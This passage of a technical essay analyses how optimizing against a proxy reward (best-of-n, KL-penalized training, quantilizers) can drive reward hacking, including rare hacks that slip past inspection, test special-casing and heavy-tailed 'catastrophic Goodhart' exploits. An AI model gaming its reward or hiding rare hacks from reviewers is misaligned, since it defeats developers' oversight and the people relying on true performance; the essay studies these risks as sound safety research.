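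Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula for best-of-n's divergence from the base policy, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound and can be far too high when answers repeat. For example, if the base policy flips a fair coin and the proxy prefers heads, selection can at most return heads every time, which is 0.69 nats from the base policy. The formula gives 5.91 for n = 1,000. It is nearly exact for long texts, because a model hardly ever writes the same one twice.

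### Why the true reward can still fall

The complaints example from the previous section shows that a bound on harm may achieve little. Here, the system samples n plans from those the staff would carry out and executes the one with the highest proxy score.

| n | Complaints closed (proxy) | Hidden cost | Bound on hidden cost | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the staff) | 46 | 4 | 4 | 42 |
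| 5 | 75 | 20 | 20 | 55 |
| 10 | 89 | 39 | 40 | 50 |
| 100 | 188 | 317 | 400 | −129 |
| 1,000 | 390 | 1,465 | 4,000 | −1,075 |

The bound holds in every row, but it grows in proportion to n, while the benefits of selection usually grow much more slowly. If proxy scores follow a bell curve, the best of 10 samples averages 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 averages 2.5 and the best of 1,000 averages 3.2. Beyond ten samples, each tenfold increase in n adds at most about one standard deviation to the average score, while the hidden harm that the bound permits grows tenfold.

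Selection also favors samples that the proxy overrates, and drawing more samples raises the chance that one of them is badly overrated. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to have overestimated the item's value.

Ordinary noise is not enough to make the true reward fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) considers a proxy equal to the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. In that case, the expected true reward always rises with the proxy, though by less. If the noise varies as much as the true reward does, the expected true reward rises half as much as the proxy. For the true reward to fall, the proxy's errors must get worse toward the top of the ranking, as in the complaints example.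 Gao and colleagues did find that the true reward rose and then fell in language models, so their reward models must have had errors of this kind.

An automatic checker has a different limit because it sometimes passes wrong answers. Suppose a model writes a correct program 20 percent of the time and a wrong program that passes the tests 5 percent of the time. If it keeps trying until a program passes, that program is correct 80 percent of the time, and allowing more attempts doesn't raise that figure. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found on two coding benchmarks that weaker models had higher rates of these false passes. When they penalized false passes, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

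### How many samples are worth drawing

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, worked out how the best n depends on the base policy and the proxy. They compared best-of-n with a better policy that the designers would like to match. Coverage, written C, is the ratio of the better policy's probability for an answer to the base policy's, averaged over the better policy's answers. If one in 20 of the base policy's answers is correct, and the better policy gives only those correct answers, in the same proportions as the base policy does, then C = 20. A high C means the base policy seldom produces what the designers want.

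Let ε be the proxy's typical (root-mean-square) error on answers from the base policy, with rewards between 0 and 1. Leaving out constants, and provided n is large enough compared with C, best-of-n falls short of the better policy by at most about

C × ln(1/ε)/n + ε × √n.

The first term shrinks as n grows because the samples are more likely to include a good answer. The second grows because selection magnifies the proxy's errors. The second term comes from a standard inequality, which says that the average error under a new policy is at most ε times the square root of the average probability ratio. For best-of-n, that ratio never exceeds n. Huang and colleagues also constructed cases where the loss does grow this way.

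Even with the best choice of n, the loss can be on the order of ε^(2/3), while the best possible method would lose only about ε. If the typical error ε is 0.001, these losses are about 0.01 and 0.001. The difference disappears if the better policy never makes any answer much more likely than C times its base probability. This happens when answers are simply right or wrong, as in the example with C = 20.

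Huang and colleagues' own method keeps the number of samples from determining how strongly it optimizes the proxy. It sets a threshold and gives each answer a weight proportional to how far its score exceeds that threshold, or zero if it doesn't. It then checks the samples in turn, accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one accepted. This approximates the policy with the best proxy reward after a penalty on chi-squared divergence. Additional samples improve the approximation without making the selection more extreme. A quantilizer that returns the first sample above a fixed score has the same advantage.

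They tested both methods on grade-school math problems with a small language model, Phi-3-Mini, and 8,192 samples per problem. The choice of reward model affected accuracy far more than the choice of method. With the weakest of four reward models, best-of-n lowered accuracy by 5.6 percent compared with a single sample, and the new method raised it by 0.9 percent, which is within the margin of error. With the largest reward model, best-of-n raised accuracy by 13.1 percent and the new method raised it by 12.4 percent.

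*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) argues that the theoretical case against best-of-n depends on how success is measured. Because people usually supply comparisons rather than numerical rewards, Sriraman and Block measure the win rate, which is the chance that a judge prefers the selected answer to one from the base policy. By this measure, best-of-n is optimal with a well-chosen n, though it still deteriorates when n is too large. They also propose a variant whose guarantee does not weaken as n grows. The win rate is a better measure for chatbots than for safety, because it counts a catastrophic answer as one loss, the same as a slightly clumsy one.

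### Softer selection

A developer who can get some true scores, perhaps from a slower and better evaluator, can use them to choose n. Khalaf and colleagues' HedgeTune takes a set of answers with both proxy and true scores and looks for the n at which the expected true reward stops rising. Their supporting theorem says that, as n grows, the expected true reward either keeps moving in one direction or turns exactly once. This holds if the true reward rises and then falls along the proxy's ranking, but not for every bounded true reward, as they state. Suppose that answers in the bottom 90 percent of the ranking are worth 0.5, the next 9 percent are worth 0, the next 0.99 percent are worth 1 and the top 0.01 percent are worth 0. The average true reward is 0.46 with one sample, 0.27 with ten, 0.62 with a hundred and almost 0 with 100,000. A search for a turning point could stop at the minimum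 between one and a hundred samples, so it is safer to check many values of n.

The same calibration works for soft best-of-n, which draws n samples and picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to e^(λ × score). At λ = 0 this is the base policy, and as λ grows it approaches ordinary best-of-n. The ratio bound of n still applies, since the system returns one of its n samples. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) shows that with enough samples the result approaches the policy that KL-regularized reinforcement learning aims for. In one test, Khalaf and colleagues made the proxy misleading only for the top 5 percent of 60,000 answers. With about 50 or more samples, soft selection with a tuned λ earned around 10 percent more true reward than best-of-n. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) extends the calibration to several scoring models,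 adjusting the weight of each.

Other methods need no true scores. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) estimates how the proxy scores for each prompt are distributed near the top and selects more cautiously where the theory predicts that errors will dominate. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) trains a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary answers. It lowers an answer's score when the network's prediction is poor, because the answer is then probably unlike those the reward model can judge.

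With a small Llama model, accuracy on grade-school math under ordinary best-of-n peaked at 79.3 percent and fell to 71.5 percent at 512 samples. With the penalty, it peaked at 82.6 percent and was still 81.1 percent at 512. But picking the most typical answer without using the reward model gave 80.3 percent at 512 samples. On a harder set of reasoning problems, picking the most typical answer scored 22.1 percent, compared with 11.0 percent for the reward model with the penalty, while the reward model alone ended at 1.7 percent. These results are good evidence for staying close to typical behavior when the reward model is poor, but they don't show how much the penalty would help when it is good.

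### A robot with a faulty simulator

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested best-of-n on a simulated robot arm that handles objects near obstacles and human hands. A fixed policy proposes up to 75 short movements, and a physics simulator predicts and scores the safety and progress of each. The arm carries out the highest-scoring one for five control steps, then the process repeats. The researchers added errors to the scoring simulator, such as misplaced objects or an arm that responds too strongly, but didn't change the simulated world the arm moves in.

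Across all 60 tasks and three kinds of simulator error, going from one candidate to 75 raised safe completion from 43.8 to 47.0 percent and lowered safety violations from 10.3 to 9.1 percent. With an accurate simulator, violations fell to 4.5 percent, so the errors removed most of the safety benefit but did not reverse it. Results did get worse on some groups of tasks. On the hardest tasks involving people, when the arm in the scoring simulator responded too strongly, safe completion fell from 82 percent with 30 candidates to 70 percent with 75. The drop amounts to six episodes in 50, and the researchers selected this group to illustrate the effect.

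Their analysis of individual decisions is more convincing. They applied a stricter rule that considers only movements the simulator predicts to be safe, and counted how often the chosen movement was unsafe. At the same moments in the same episodes, the rule chose an unsafe movement 95 times with five candidates and 161 times with 75. A safety filter that relies on the faulty simulator cannot catch these cases, because the simulator wrongly predicts they are safe. Soft selection helped modestly, reducing violations across all tasks from 9.5 to 7.2 percent with the overly responsive arm.

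The ratio bound offers this robot little protection. An episode can include 40 separate choices, so with 75 candidates at each, the bound for a whole episode is 75⁴⁰, or about 10⁷⁵.

### An unchanged model and a growing bill

Best-of-n does not change the model, so the model learns nothing from it. If the base policy solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, best-of-100 solves it at most 1 percent of the time, even with a perfect proxy. Each answer also takes about n times as much compute to generate. Reaching a distance of 10 nats from the base policy takes about 60,000 samples per answer, and reaching 20 nats would take about 1.3 billion. This compute requirement limits optimization, though developers have a commercial reason to remove that limit.

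In *BOND*, Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) remove the need to draw n samples for each answer by training the model to produce in one attempt what best-of-n would have selected. They can then repeat the process from the improved model. Taking the best of n samples from a best-of-n policy is equivalent to taking the best of n² from the original, so ten rounds of best-of-2 amount to best-of-1,024. The cap on the probability ratio doubles with every round, while the amount of training grows only in proportion to the number of rounds. The trained model also only approximates best-of-n selection, so the cap no longer strictly holds.

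## What does a KL penalty limit, and what can slip through it?

Developers usually avoid the cost of repeated sampling by training the model on the proxy, with a KL penalty to hold it near the base policy. Training then maximizes

expected proxy reward − β × KL(new‖base),

where β is the price of distance, in units of reward per nat. The penalty can stay very small even if the policy does a few things far more often than people would.

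### The best policy under the penalty

Write r(a) for the proxy reward of action a. Moving a little probability onto a gains r(a) per unit of probability and adds β × (ln(p(a)/b(a)) + 1) to the penalty. At the best policy, no move from one action to another can help, so r(a) − β × ln(p(a)/b(a)) has the same value for every action. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives this condition with a Lagrange multiplier. Solving it for the probability gives

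p*(a) = b(a) × exp(r(a)/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof that no other policy does as well. Substituting p* into the definition of KL turns the objective, for any policy p, into

β × (ln Z − KL(p‖p*)).

Only the second term depends on p, and it is smallest when p equals p*. If a model can't represent p* exactly, the best p is the closest one to p* that it can represent.

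The complaints example shows how p* differs from a quantilizer. The table applies the formula to the same ten actions and hidden costs.

| Policy | Chance of closing everything unread | Complaints closed (proxy) | Hidden cost | True reward | KL from the staff (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The staff | 0.1% | 46 | 4 | 42 | 0 |
| KL penalty, β = 150 | 2.0% | 60 | 49 | 11 | 0.06 |
| KL penalty, β = 100 | 8.3% | 91 | 190 | −99 | 0.33 |
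| KL penalty, β = 50 | 88% | 448 | 1,933 | −1,485 | 5.73 |
| 0.1-quantilizer | 1.0% | 94 | 40 | 54 | 1.96 |

With β = 100, the penalized policy closes about as many complaints as the quantilizer, and its KL divergence from the staff is one-sixth as large, but it does nearly five times the hidden harm. This is because the penalized policy weights each action by the size of its score. Closing everything unread scores 500, which multiplies its weight by e⁵, or about 148. Sending a stock reply scores 200, which multiplies its weight by only 7.4. A quantilizer uses only the ranking of the scores and makes both actions ten times as likely. A proxy that greatly inflates a few scores is therefore much more dangerous under a KL penalty than with a quantilizer.

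A strong enough penalty makes many imperfect proxies useful. When β is large, the change in true reward is approximately the covariance of proxy and true reward under the base policy, divided by β. A small step therefore helps whenever the two correlate positively in ordinary behavior. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a related result, which it calls Goldilocks' law. However little information the designers supply about the true reward, some proxy improves on present performance if the penalty keeps the agent close enough to its starting distribution. The complaints count ranks eight of the ten actions perfectly, but its overall covariance with true reward is negative because the two rare bad actions have such high scores and such low true reward. Even slight optimization of the count therefore lowers the true reward.

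### The penalty as Bayesian updating

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out that p* has the form of Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior probability by the strength of the evidence and then normalizes. Here the base policy is the prior and exp(r(a)/β) is the strength of the evidence. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) applies the same equivalence to agents, with whole sequences of states in place of single answers.

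This reading explains why the penalty preserves variety. Without the penalty, the best policy always gives the highest-scoring answer, even if the reward is perfect. Korbak and colleagues argue that a language model should remain a distribution over many answers, partly because the distribution reflects how unsure the model is.

It also gives β a meaning when the reward for an answer is the log of the probability that a person would approve of it. With β = 1, p* is exactly the base policy conditioned on approval, so an answer with a 90 percent chance of approval gains a factor of two over one with a 45 percent chance. With β = 0.02, the factor is 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, as though the policy had been conditioned on 50 independent approvals. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) recommends log-probability rewards because they make it clearer what the model is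 updating on. It adds that with no penalty the update is infinite, which amounts to treating the reward as absolute truth.

Evidence from the reward model is the weak point for safety. If the model overrates a bad answer, Bayesian updating treats that score like accurate evidence. Hubinger and colleagues also point out a subtler problem, which is that a reward for helpfulness might amount to conditioning on "this is a very helpful AI" or on "this is an AI pretending to be helpful", and we can't tell which from the score.

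Korbak and colleagues also list gaps in their account, including why the reward in RLHF experiments grows roughly with the square root of the KL divergence. Normally distributed scores would produce this pattern. If scores under the base policy have a standard deviation of σ, the formula for p* raises their average by σ × √(2 × KL), so a KL divergence of 10 nats raises it by about 4.5 standard deviations.

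### Equal rewards keep their base odds

Dividing the formula for one action by the formula for another removes Z:

p*(a)/p*(a′) = (b(a)/b(a′)) × exp((r(a) − r(a′))/β).

If two answers earn the same reward, the last factor is 1 and their odds stay what they were in the base policy, whatever the value of β. This matters for RLVR, where a checker gives 1 to everything that passes and 0 to everything else. The earlier coding model writes a correct program 20 percent of the time and a wrong one that passes the tests 5 percent of the time. Under the best policy, one accepted program in five is still wrong, as before training. As β shrinks, the programs that fail the tests disappear, so wrong programs that pass rise from 5 percent of all output toward 20 percent. The KL divergence from the base policy is at most ln 4, or 1.39 nats.

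The penalty preserves the base policy's odds between two answers only when their rewards are exactly equal. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) stress that small differences in reward become exponential differences in probability. With β = 0.001, their example of a low setting, a hack that scores 0.01 more than an honest answer has its odds against that answer multiplied by about 22,000. They are concerned about lost variety, since accepted answers that the base policy rarely gives stay rare. They correct this by adding reward to such answers until all the good ones are equally likely. If the checker accepts a rare hack, this correction would make the hack as likely as ordinary solutions, removing a protection that the plain penalty provides.

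Real training may not preserve the odds. Dymetman built a tiny model that generates three-symbol strings from a three-symbol alphabet, with a checker that accepts a string if its first and last symbols match. Each symbol the model generates depends only on the previous one, so the model cannot represent p*. With β = 0.1, it put 97 percent of its probability on a single string, 000. It gave almost no probability to the six accepted strings whose middle symbol differs from the other two, although these made up about half of the base policy's accepted output. Training favored what was easy to represent and still high-scoring. In a coding task, special-casing the tests may well be easier to learn than a general solution, and then a hack could displace honest answers with the same reward. A three-symbol toy model can't show how often this happens in large models.

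KL(new‖base) does little to prevent such narrowing because it doesn't penalize a policy for dropping things the base policy does. *ARMOR* (2026) notes that a model can collapse onto a few "shortcut" behaviors with little penalty if the reference policy already contains them. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) describes a similar loophole in training that rewards a model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. The penalty adds up over all the tokens, but the reward depends only on the few tokens of the final answer, so a model can gain most of the reward for a small part of the penalty by changing those tokens and leaving its reasoning as it was.

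The code may also optimize something slightly different from the formula. Implementations vary in the KL's direction, its normalization and how they estimate it from samples. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives the weighting each variant needs to produce the intended gradient when the samples come from an older version of the policy.

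### What a budget allows for a rare event

Suppose people do something disastrous once in a million episodes. Taylor's bound implies that a 0.01-quantilizer does it at most once in 10,000 episodes. The quantilizer's KL from the base policy is 4.6 nats.

Another policy could spend the same 4.6 nats on the disaster alone. It raises the probability of the disaster to μ and scales everything else down evenly, which costs

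KL = μ × ln(μ/10⁻⁶) + (1 − μ) × ln((1 − μ)/(1 − 10⁻⁶)).

Dymetman shows that no policy can reach the probability μ with a smaller KL divergence. For μ = 0.38, the first term of the divergence is 0.38 × ln(380,000) = 4.88 and the second is 0.62 × ln(0.62) = −0.30. The total is about 4.6 nats, the same as for the quantilizer, and this policy causes the disaster in 38 percent of episodes. For μ = 0.76, the terms are 10.29 and −0.34, so a policy limited to 10 nats can cause the disaster in about 76 percent of episodes.

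| KL (nats) | Highest probability of the disaster under a KL budget | Highest probability under a quantilizer with the same KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 0.00011% |
| 1 | 9.5% | 0.00027% |
| 4.6 | 38% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 76% | 2.2% |
| 13.8 | 100% | 100% |

A KL budget hardly becomes more protective when the disaster is rarer among people. If they cause it once in a billion episodes, the quantilizer's bound falls a thousandfold, to one in 10 million, but a KL budget of 4.6 nats still allows a probability of about 25 percent, because KL divergence depends on the log of the base probability. If people almost never do something, a cap on the probability ratio therefore ensures that the system almost never will either, but a KL budget of ordinary size does not.

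These are worst cases, and optimization pushes a policy toward them only if the proxy rewards the disaster. Suppose the proxy scores the disaster A higher than everything else, and scores everything else equally. Under p*, the odds of the disaster are then about 10⁻⁶ × exp(A/β). If A is ten times β, the disaster happens 2 percent of the time. At 13.8 times β it happens half the time, and at 17 times β it happens 96 percent of the time. Because the probability rises so sharply over a narrow range of A/β, the designers need to know how badly the proxy can overrate an action to set β high enough. This fits the experience of Cohen and colleagues, whose constant penalty either stopped having an effect or stopped the agent from learning.

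Some developers also replace the reference model during training. *ARMOR* describes a phase in which the current best model becomes the new reference, and calls this typical of long training runs. After each replacement, the penalty no longer counts earlier drift. Suppose a model is trained in three phases, each with a new reference, and in each phase it learns to produce only the top hundredth of what it produced at the start. It ends each phase 4.6 nats from that phase's reference, but by the end of the third it is 13.8 nats from the original model, and behavior that used to appear in one in a million episodes now appears in all of them.

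### When errors have heavy tails

So far the inflated scores have had a fixed size, but the penalty can fail more completely if the proxy's errors have no practical limit. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Wealth and stock returns are familiar examples, whereas normal distributions are light-tailed.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied a proxy that equals the true reward plus an error. They proved that if the proxy is heavy-tailed and has a finite average under the base policy, then no matter how high the target proxy reward or how small the KL budget, some policy reaches that target within the budget.

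The construction takes the outcomes with reward above a very high threshold t and raises their total probability to c/t, for a constant c. Together, these outcomes add at least about c to the expected reward. The KL divergence is about (c/t) × ln(1/T), where T is the base probability of exceeding t. If the reward has a heavy tail, ln(1/T) grows more slowly than t, so the KL divergence shrinks toward zero as t rises.

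For a concrete case, suppose the chance that the proxy exceeds t is t⁻² for any t above 1. A reward above 10,000 then has a base probability of 10⁻⁸. Raising it to one in 1,000 costs

0.001 × ln(0.001/10⁻⁸) + 0.999 × ln(0.999) = 0.0115 − 0.0010 = 0.0105 nats.

It adds at least 10 to the expected reward, since one episode in 1,000 now earns more than 10,000. With this tail, rewards above 10,000 average 20,000, so the gain is about 20, compared with the base policy's average reward of only 2.

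| Threshold t | Base probability | New probability | KL (nats) | Gain in expected proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻³ | 0.0105 | at least 10 |
| 10⁶ | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁵ | 0.00015 | at least 10 |
| 10⁸ | 10⁻¹⁶ | 10⁻⁷ | 0.000002 | at least 10 |
| 10⁸ | 10⁻¹⁶ | 10⁻⁴ | 0.0027 | at least 10,000 |

If the tail falls like e⁻ᵗ, a small KL divergence can't produce such a large gain. Raising the probability of outcomes above 10,000 to one in 1,000 would take about 10 nats, and getting the same average gain with a higher threshold would also take about 10 nats.

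Kwa and colleagues prove that if the true reward is light-tailed, its average approaches the base policy's as the KL shrinks to zero. For example, if the true reward is normally distributed, a policy 0.0105 nats from the base policy can change its average by at most 0.145 standard deviations. A policy can therefore get arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no gain in true reward, an outcome they call catastrophic Goodhart. They extend the proof to language models by treating the text so far as the state and letting the reward depend only on the finished text.

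If the true reward is also heavy-tailed, a KL limit barely constrains it. Thomas Kwa's LessWrong post, *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, warns that the true reward "could even go to minus infinity".

### When a KL penalty is enough

Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the true reward and the error are both light-tailed and independent of each other, and the true reward has no upper limit, then the best policy's true reward grows without bound as β falls toward zero. The formula for p* makes this plausible. The term exp((true reward + error)/β) splits into one factor for the true reward and one for the error, so the two shift separately and the error cannot prevent the true reward from rising.

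The doubtful assumption is independence, which requires that the proxy be no more likely to overrate bad answers than good ones. Kwa and colleagues think reward models probably violate it. They give a case in which the theorem's conclusion fails under a similar model of optimization, which selects every answer above a high proxy score. Let the true reward be normal with a standard deviation of 1. Answers with a true reward between −1 and 1 get a normal error with a standard deviation of 2, and all other answers get none. The proxy is unbiased at every level of quality. But a score of 10 almost always comes from a middling answer with a large positive error, because answers with a true reward of 10 are far rarer. As the required score rises without limit, the average true reward of the selected answers levels off at 1.

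Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, examine dependence between goal and error more systematically, also by selecting everything above a high proxy score. When goal and error are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error, the goal keeps rising with the proxy, even if the two are correlated. It changes by (a + c)/(a + b + 2c) per unit of proxy, where a and b are the variances of goal and error and c is their covariance. When a is greater than b, a + c is always positive. If the error varies more than the goal and tends to be large where the goal is low, a + c can be negative, and selection then lowers the goal even though both tails are light. For example, with a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the goal falls by 0.25 per unit of proxy.

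In their heavy-tailed example, large errors tend to occur where the goal's value is low. Selection then drives that value to its minimum, which is worse than the return to the base level that Kwa and colleagues describe. With a somewhat lighter tail, the goal's value falls faster. So the shape of the tail alone doesn't determine the outcome, and designers would also need to know what the most overrated answers are like.

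### Tests on open reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other called Starling 7B-alpha. They used each model to score 30,000 strings of 1,024 random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 shorter texts by the chatbot Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia model's scores looked approximately normal, as did Starling's scores for the chatbot's texts, but Starling's scores for the random strings were ambiguous. The researchers consider the chatbot's texts more relevant because no developer would use random tokens as a base policy.

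Sampling gives little information about the extreme tail, so they also ran an automated search for token strings that Starling scores very highly. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the chatbot. But the chatbot was so unlikely to produce it that using it in 1 percent of answers would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. Ordinary selection among the chatbot's own answers would raise the average reward far more at the same KL divergence.

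This is decent evidence that the theorem's route to high reward with little KL divergence isn't available in these two models, but it isn't proof, because the search covered hardly any of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings. The experiments also measured the tail of the reward, not of the error, although a light-tailed reward with a heavy-tailed error would be an odd coincidence.

In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the true reward fell under optimization, which is puzzling because the positive theorem predicts a steady rise if reward models have light tails. Kwa and colleagues suggest that errors and quality were not independent, perhaps because the answers with the largest errors had features that people dislike. They conclude that KL regularization alone cannot explain why RLHF works as well as it does.

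Other kinds of reward are more likely to have heavy tails. Kwa's post mentions agents that exploit bugs in physics simulators to get values thousands of times larger than normal, and agents that could persuade a grader to write down an enormous number. It also mentions an agent that maximizes its expected wealth, which might try to hack its bank account despite a tiny chance of success, even though the gain would not benefit its owners proportionately.

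### Bounded rewards

The simplest remedy is to bound the proxy. If every reward is between 0 and 1, no policy can gain more than 1, so the construction with ever higher thresholds is impossible.

Bounded rewards also make the KL penalty much more like a quantilizer. The factor exp(r(a)/β) is then between 1 and e^(1/β), and Z is at least 1, so for every action

p*(a) ≤ e^(1/β) × b(a).

This caps the probability ratio, but the cap is useful only if β is fairly large. With β = 0.22, the cap is about 100, like that of a 0.01-quantilizer. With β = 0.05, it is nearly 500 million, which gives no protection against a one-in-a-million disaster, and with β = 0.001, it has 435 digits. The cap also applies only to the exact optimum, which training can miss, as it did with Dymetman's three-symbol model. So when developers use a 0-or-1 checker with a very small β, there is practically no limit on how often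 the model does something rare, even though the reward is bounded.

It also matters whether designers bound the average reward or the reward for each outcome. Kwa and colleagues consider a bounded function of the average. Once the average is near the ceiling, the agent can improve its score only by reducing the KL penalty. With heavy tails, it can keep the average high with hardly any KL divergence, so every near-optimal policy has almost no true gain. Bounding each outcome avoids this but can introduce a different error. For example, clipping a stock-trading agent's rewards can give it the same reward for losing a thousand dollars as for losing a billion.

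### Capped ratios

A direct cap on the probability ratio, as in a quantilizer, limits how much a policy can gain from heavy tails, even when rewards are unbounded. In the t⁻² example, a cap of 100 lets a policy raise the chance of a reward above 10,000 from 10⁻⁸ to at most 10⁻⁶, which adds about 0.02 to the expected proxy reward. The highest average proxy reward possible under this cap is 20, which a policy gets by always choosing from the top 1 percent. According to Kwa's post, such a cap still yields positive true reward when errors are heavy-tailed.

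Statisticians have used stricter distances than KL when rare events dominate an average. *Robust bounds on risk-sensitive functionals via Renyi divergence* (2013) extends earlier KL-based bounds by using Rényi divergence, a family that includes KL at one setting and the log of the largest probability ratio at its extreme. Chi-squared penalties are a compromise between KL and the largest ratio. None of these limits protects against bad behavior that a learned imitator wrongly treats as common.

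A hard limit on KL is a weaker substitute. It bounds the true reward as well as the distance, and Kwa and colleagues think the gain in true reward would probably be close to zero if errors are heavy-tailed. They consider an agent that can adjust the quality of its ordinary answers, how often it hacks and how extreme each hack is. More extreme hacks use more of the KL budget, so the agent must either hack less often or lower the quality of its ordinary answers. When hacks already supply nearly all of the proxy reward, the agent loses less of that reward by lowering quality than by hacking less often.

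### Would training find such policies?

The theorem shows that these policies exist. Kwa and colleagues accept that training may not lead to them. They think it more likely that proxy reward and KL would both keep growing, possibly along with the true reward.

Reinforcement learning can reinforce only what the model tries, so rarity is the main obstacle to learning a hack. An outcome with a base probability of 10⁻⁸ turns up about once in 100 million samples, so a run of a million samples has about a 1 percent chance of producing it. But a model can reach rare behavior in stages. If a hack with that probability consists of four independent habits, each of which appears once in 100 episodes and raises the reward a little, training can teach them one after another. A capable model might also work out how the grader operates and go straight to the hack. Rarity is therefore much less reassuring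 for strong models than for weak ones.

There is some experimental evidence that training exploits heavy tails. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters against a small reward model, the proxy, and used a stronger reward model as the gold reward. Like Kwa and colleagues, they note that common open reward models look roughly light-tailed on ordinary prompts, so they made the tails heavy by raising each score to the 6th, 8th or 10th power and keeping its sign. When they trained on these altered scores with a KL penalty, the gold reward rose at first and then collapsed, while the proxy reward generally kept rising. The gold reward usually rose and leveled off under stricter Rényi penalties.

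The alteration left the ranking of answers unchanged, so best-of-n and a quantilizer would have selected the same answers without it. The damage came from the size of the scores, as in the complaints example. In another test, the researchers trained a model to find strings of tokens that a reward model overrates, which produced heavier tails without any artificial power. An outside evaluator's score again rose and then fell under the KL penalty.

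In both tests, the collapse came as the KL divergence from the base model grew. The tests therefore confirm that heavy tails make a KL penalty unreliable, but neither produced the extreme policies in the theorem, which hack the reward while staying almost indistinguishable from the base model.

Such policies would be hard to notice by reading their output. If a model hacks once in 1,000 episodes, someone who reads 500 of them has a 61 percent chance of seeing no hacks. A reader of Kwa's post objected that the hacks would have to occur during training and that rewards large enough to shape the policy would stand out as outliers. Kwa called this a fair criticism and changed "impossible" to "difficult" in the passage about detection. He still worries about future training methods that optimize better and are too opaque for people to inspect the rewards. With present methods, developers can record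 every reward and read the highest-scoring episodes first, which would reveal these hacks much sooner than reading episodes at random.

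## What if the human policy is known only through a learned imitator?

Every guarantee so far is stated in terms of distance from the base policy. If the base policy is a learned model of human behavior, an optimized policy can stay within its limit and still do things that people never do. Cohen and colleagues argue that this problem gets worse as agents become more capable. In a new situation, a good imitator must assign some probability to strange behavior, and an optimizer can search for that behavior and repeat it.

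### Closeness does not carry over

With ordinary distances, two points that are both near a third point can't be far from each other. KL divergence breaks this rule, and Cohen and colleagues need only two lines to prove it. Suppose people never take a certain action, the imitator takes it 0.5 percent of the time, and the new policy behaves exactly like the imitator. Then

- KL(new‖imitator) is 0,
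- KL(people‖imitator) is −ln(0.995), or about 0.005 nats, and
- KL(new‖people) is infinite, because the new policy sometimes does what people never do.

Imitation learning reduces only the second figure, which shrinks toward zero if the imitator and the new policy take the action less often, while the third stays infinite.

The problem arises even when all the quantities are finite. Suppose people take the action one time in a billion and the imitator takes it one time in a thousand. This error adds only 0.001 nats to the imitator's divergence from people. A policy that takes the action 10 percent of the time is 0.37 nats from the imitator. Its largest probability ratio relative to the imitator is 100, which satisfies the limit for a 0.01-quantilizer, but the ratio relative to people's behavior is 100 million.

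In a familiar situation, plenty of data would correct an imitator that overestimates how often humans take an action. If it assigns the action a probability of one in a thousand, the action should appear about 1,000 times in a million recorded decisions, and if it never appears, training will lower the estimate. The overestimate persists in situations with few recordings or none.

### An ideal imitator

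Cohen and colleagues prove their main theorem for an idealized Bayesian imitator, not for a neural network. A Bayesian imitator starts with many hypotheses about how the demonstrators choose their actions and gives each a weight. After each recorded action, it updates the weights by Bayes' rule, which raises the weight of hypotheses that gave the action a high probability. Its prediction is the weighted average of the hypotheses' predictions.

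Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s, is the version with the broadest set of hypotheses. They are all the computer programs that could generate the data, and a program n bits long starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ. Each additional bit halves the weight, which is a precise form of Occam's razor. No computer can do the full calculation, but theorists use it as a model of very careful prediction.

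The Kolmogorov complexity of something, written K, is the length of the shortest program that produces or recognizes it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it. A record of a million coin flips almost always has a complexity of about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the record can produce it.

### How one new event loosens the constraint

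In the theorem, trusted people take the first actions and an agent takes over later. The agent maximizes some reward, and a KL budget keeps it near the Bayesian imitator. At some point an event E, which can be any condition on the history so far, happens for the first time. In the earlier example, E could be the company receiving a complaint written in Icelandic.

The proof compares two kinds of hypotheses about the staff. One is that they handle complaints in their usual way. The other is that they do so until the first Icelandic complaint arrives, then do whatever closes the most complaints. Every record from before that complaint fits both equally well, even though the second sounds absurd.

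1. Take any program in the imitator's collection and write a modified copy, which behaves like the original until E happens and then searches for a policy with nearly the highest possible reward and follows it.
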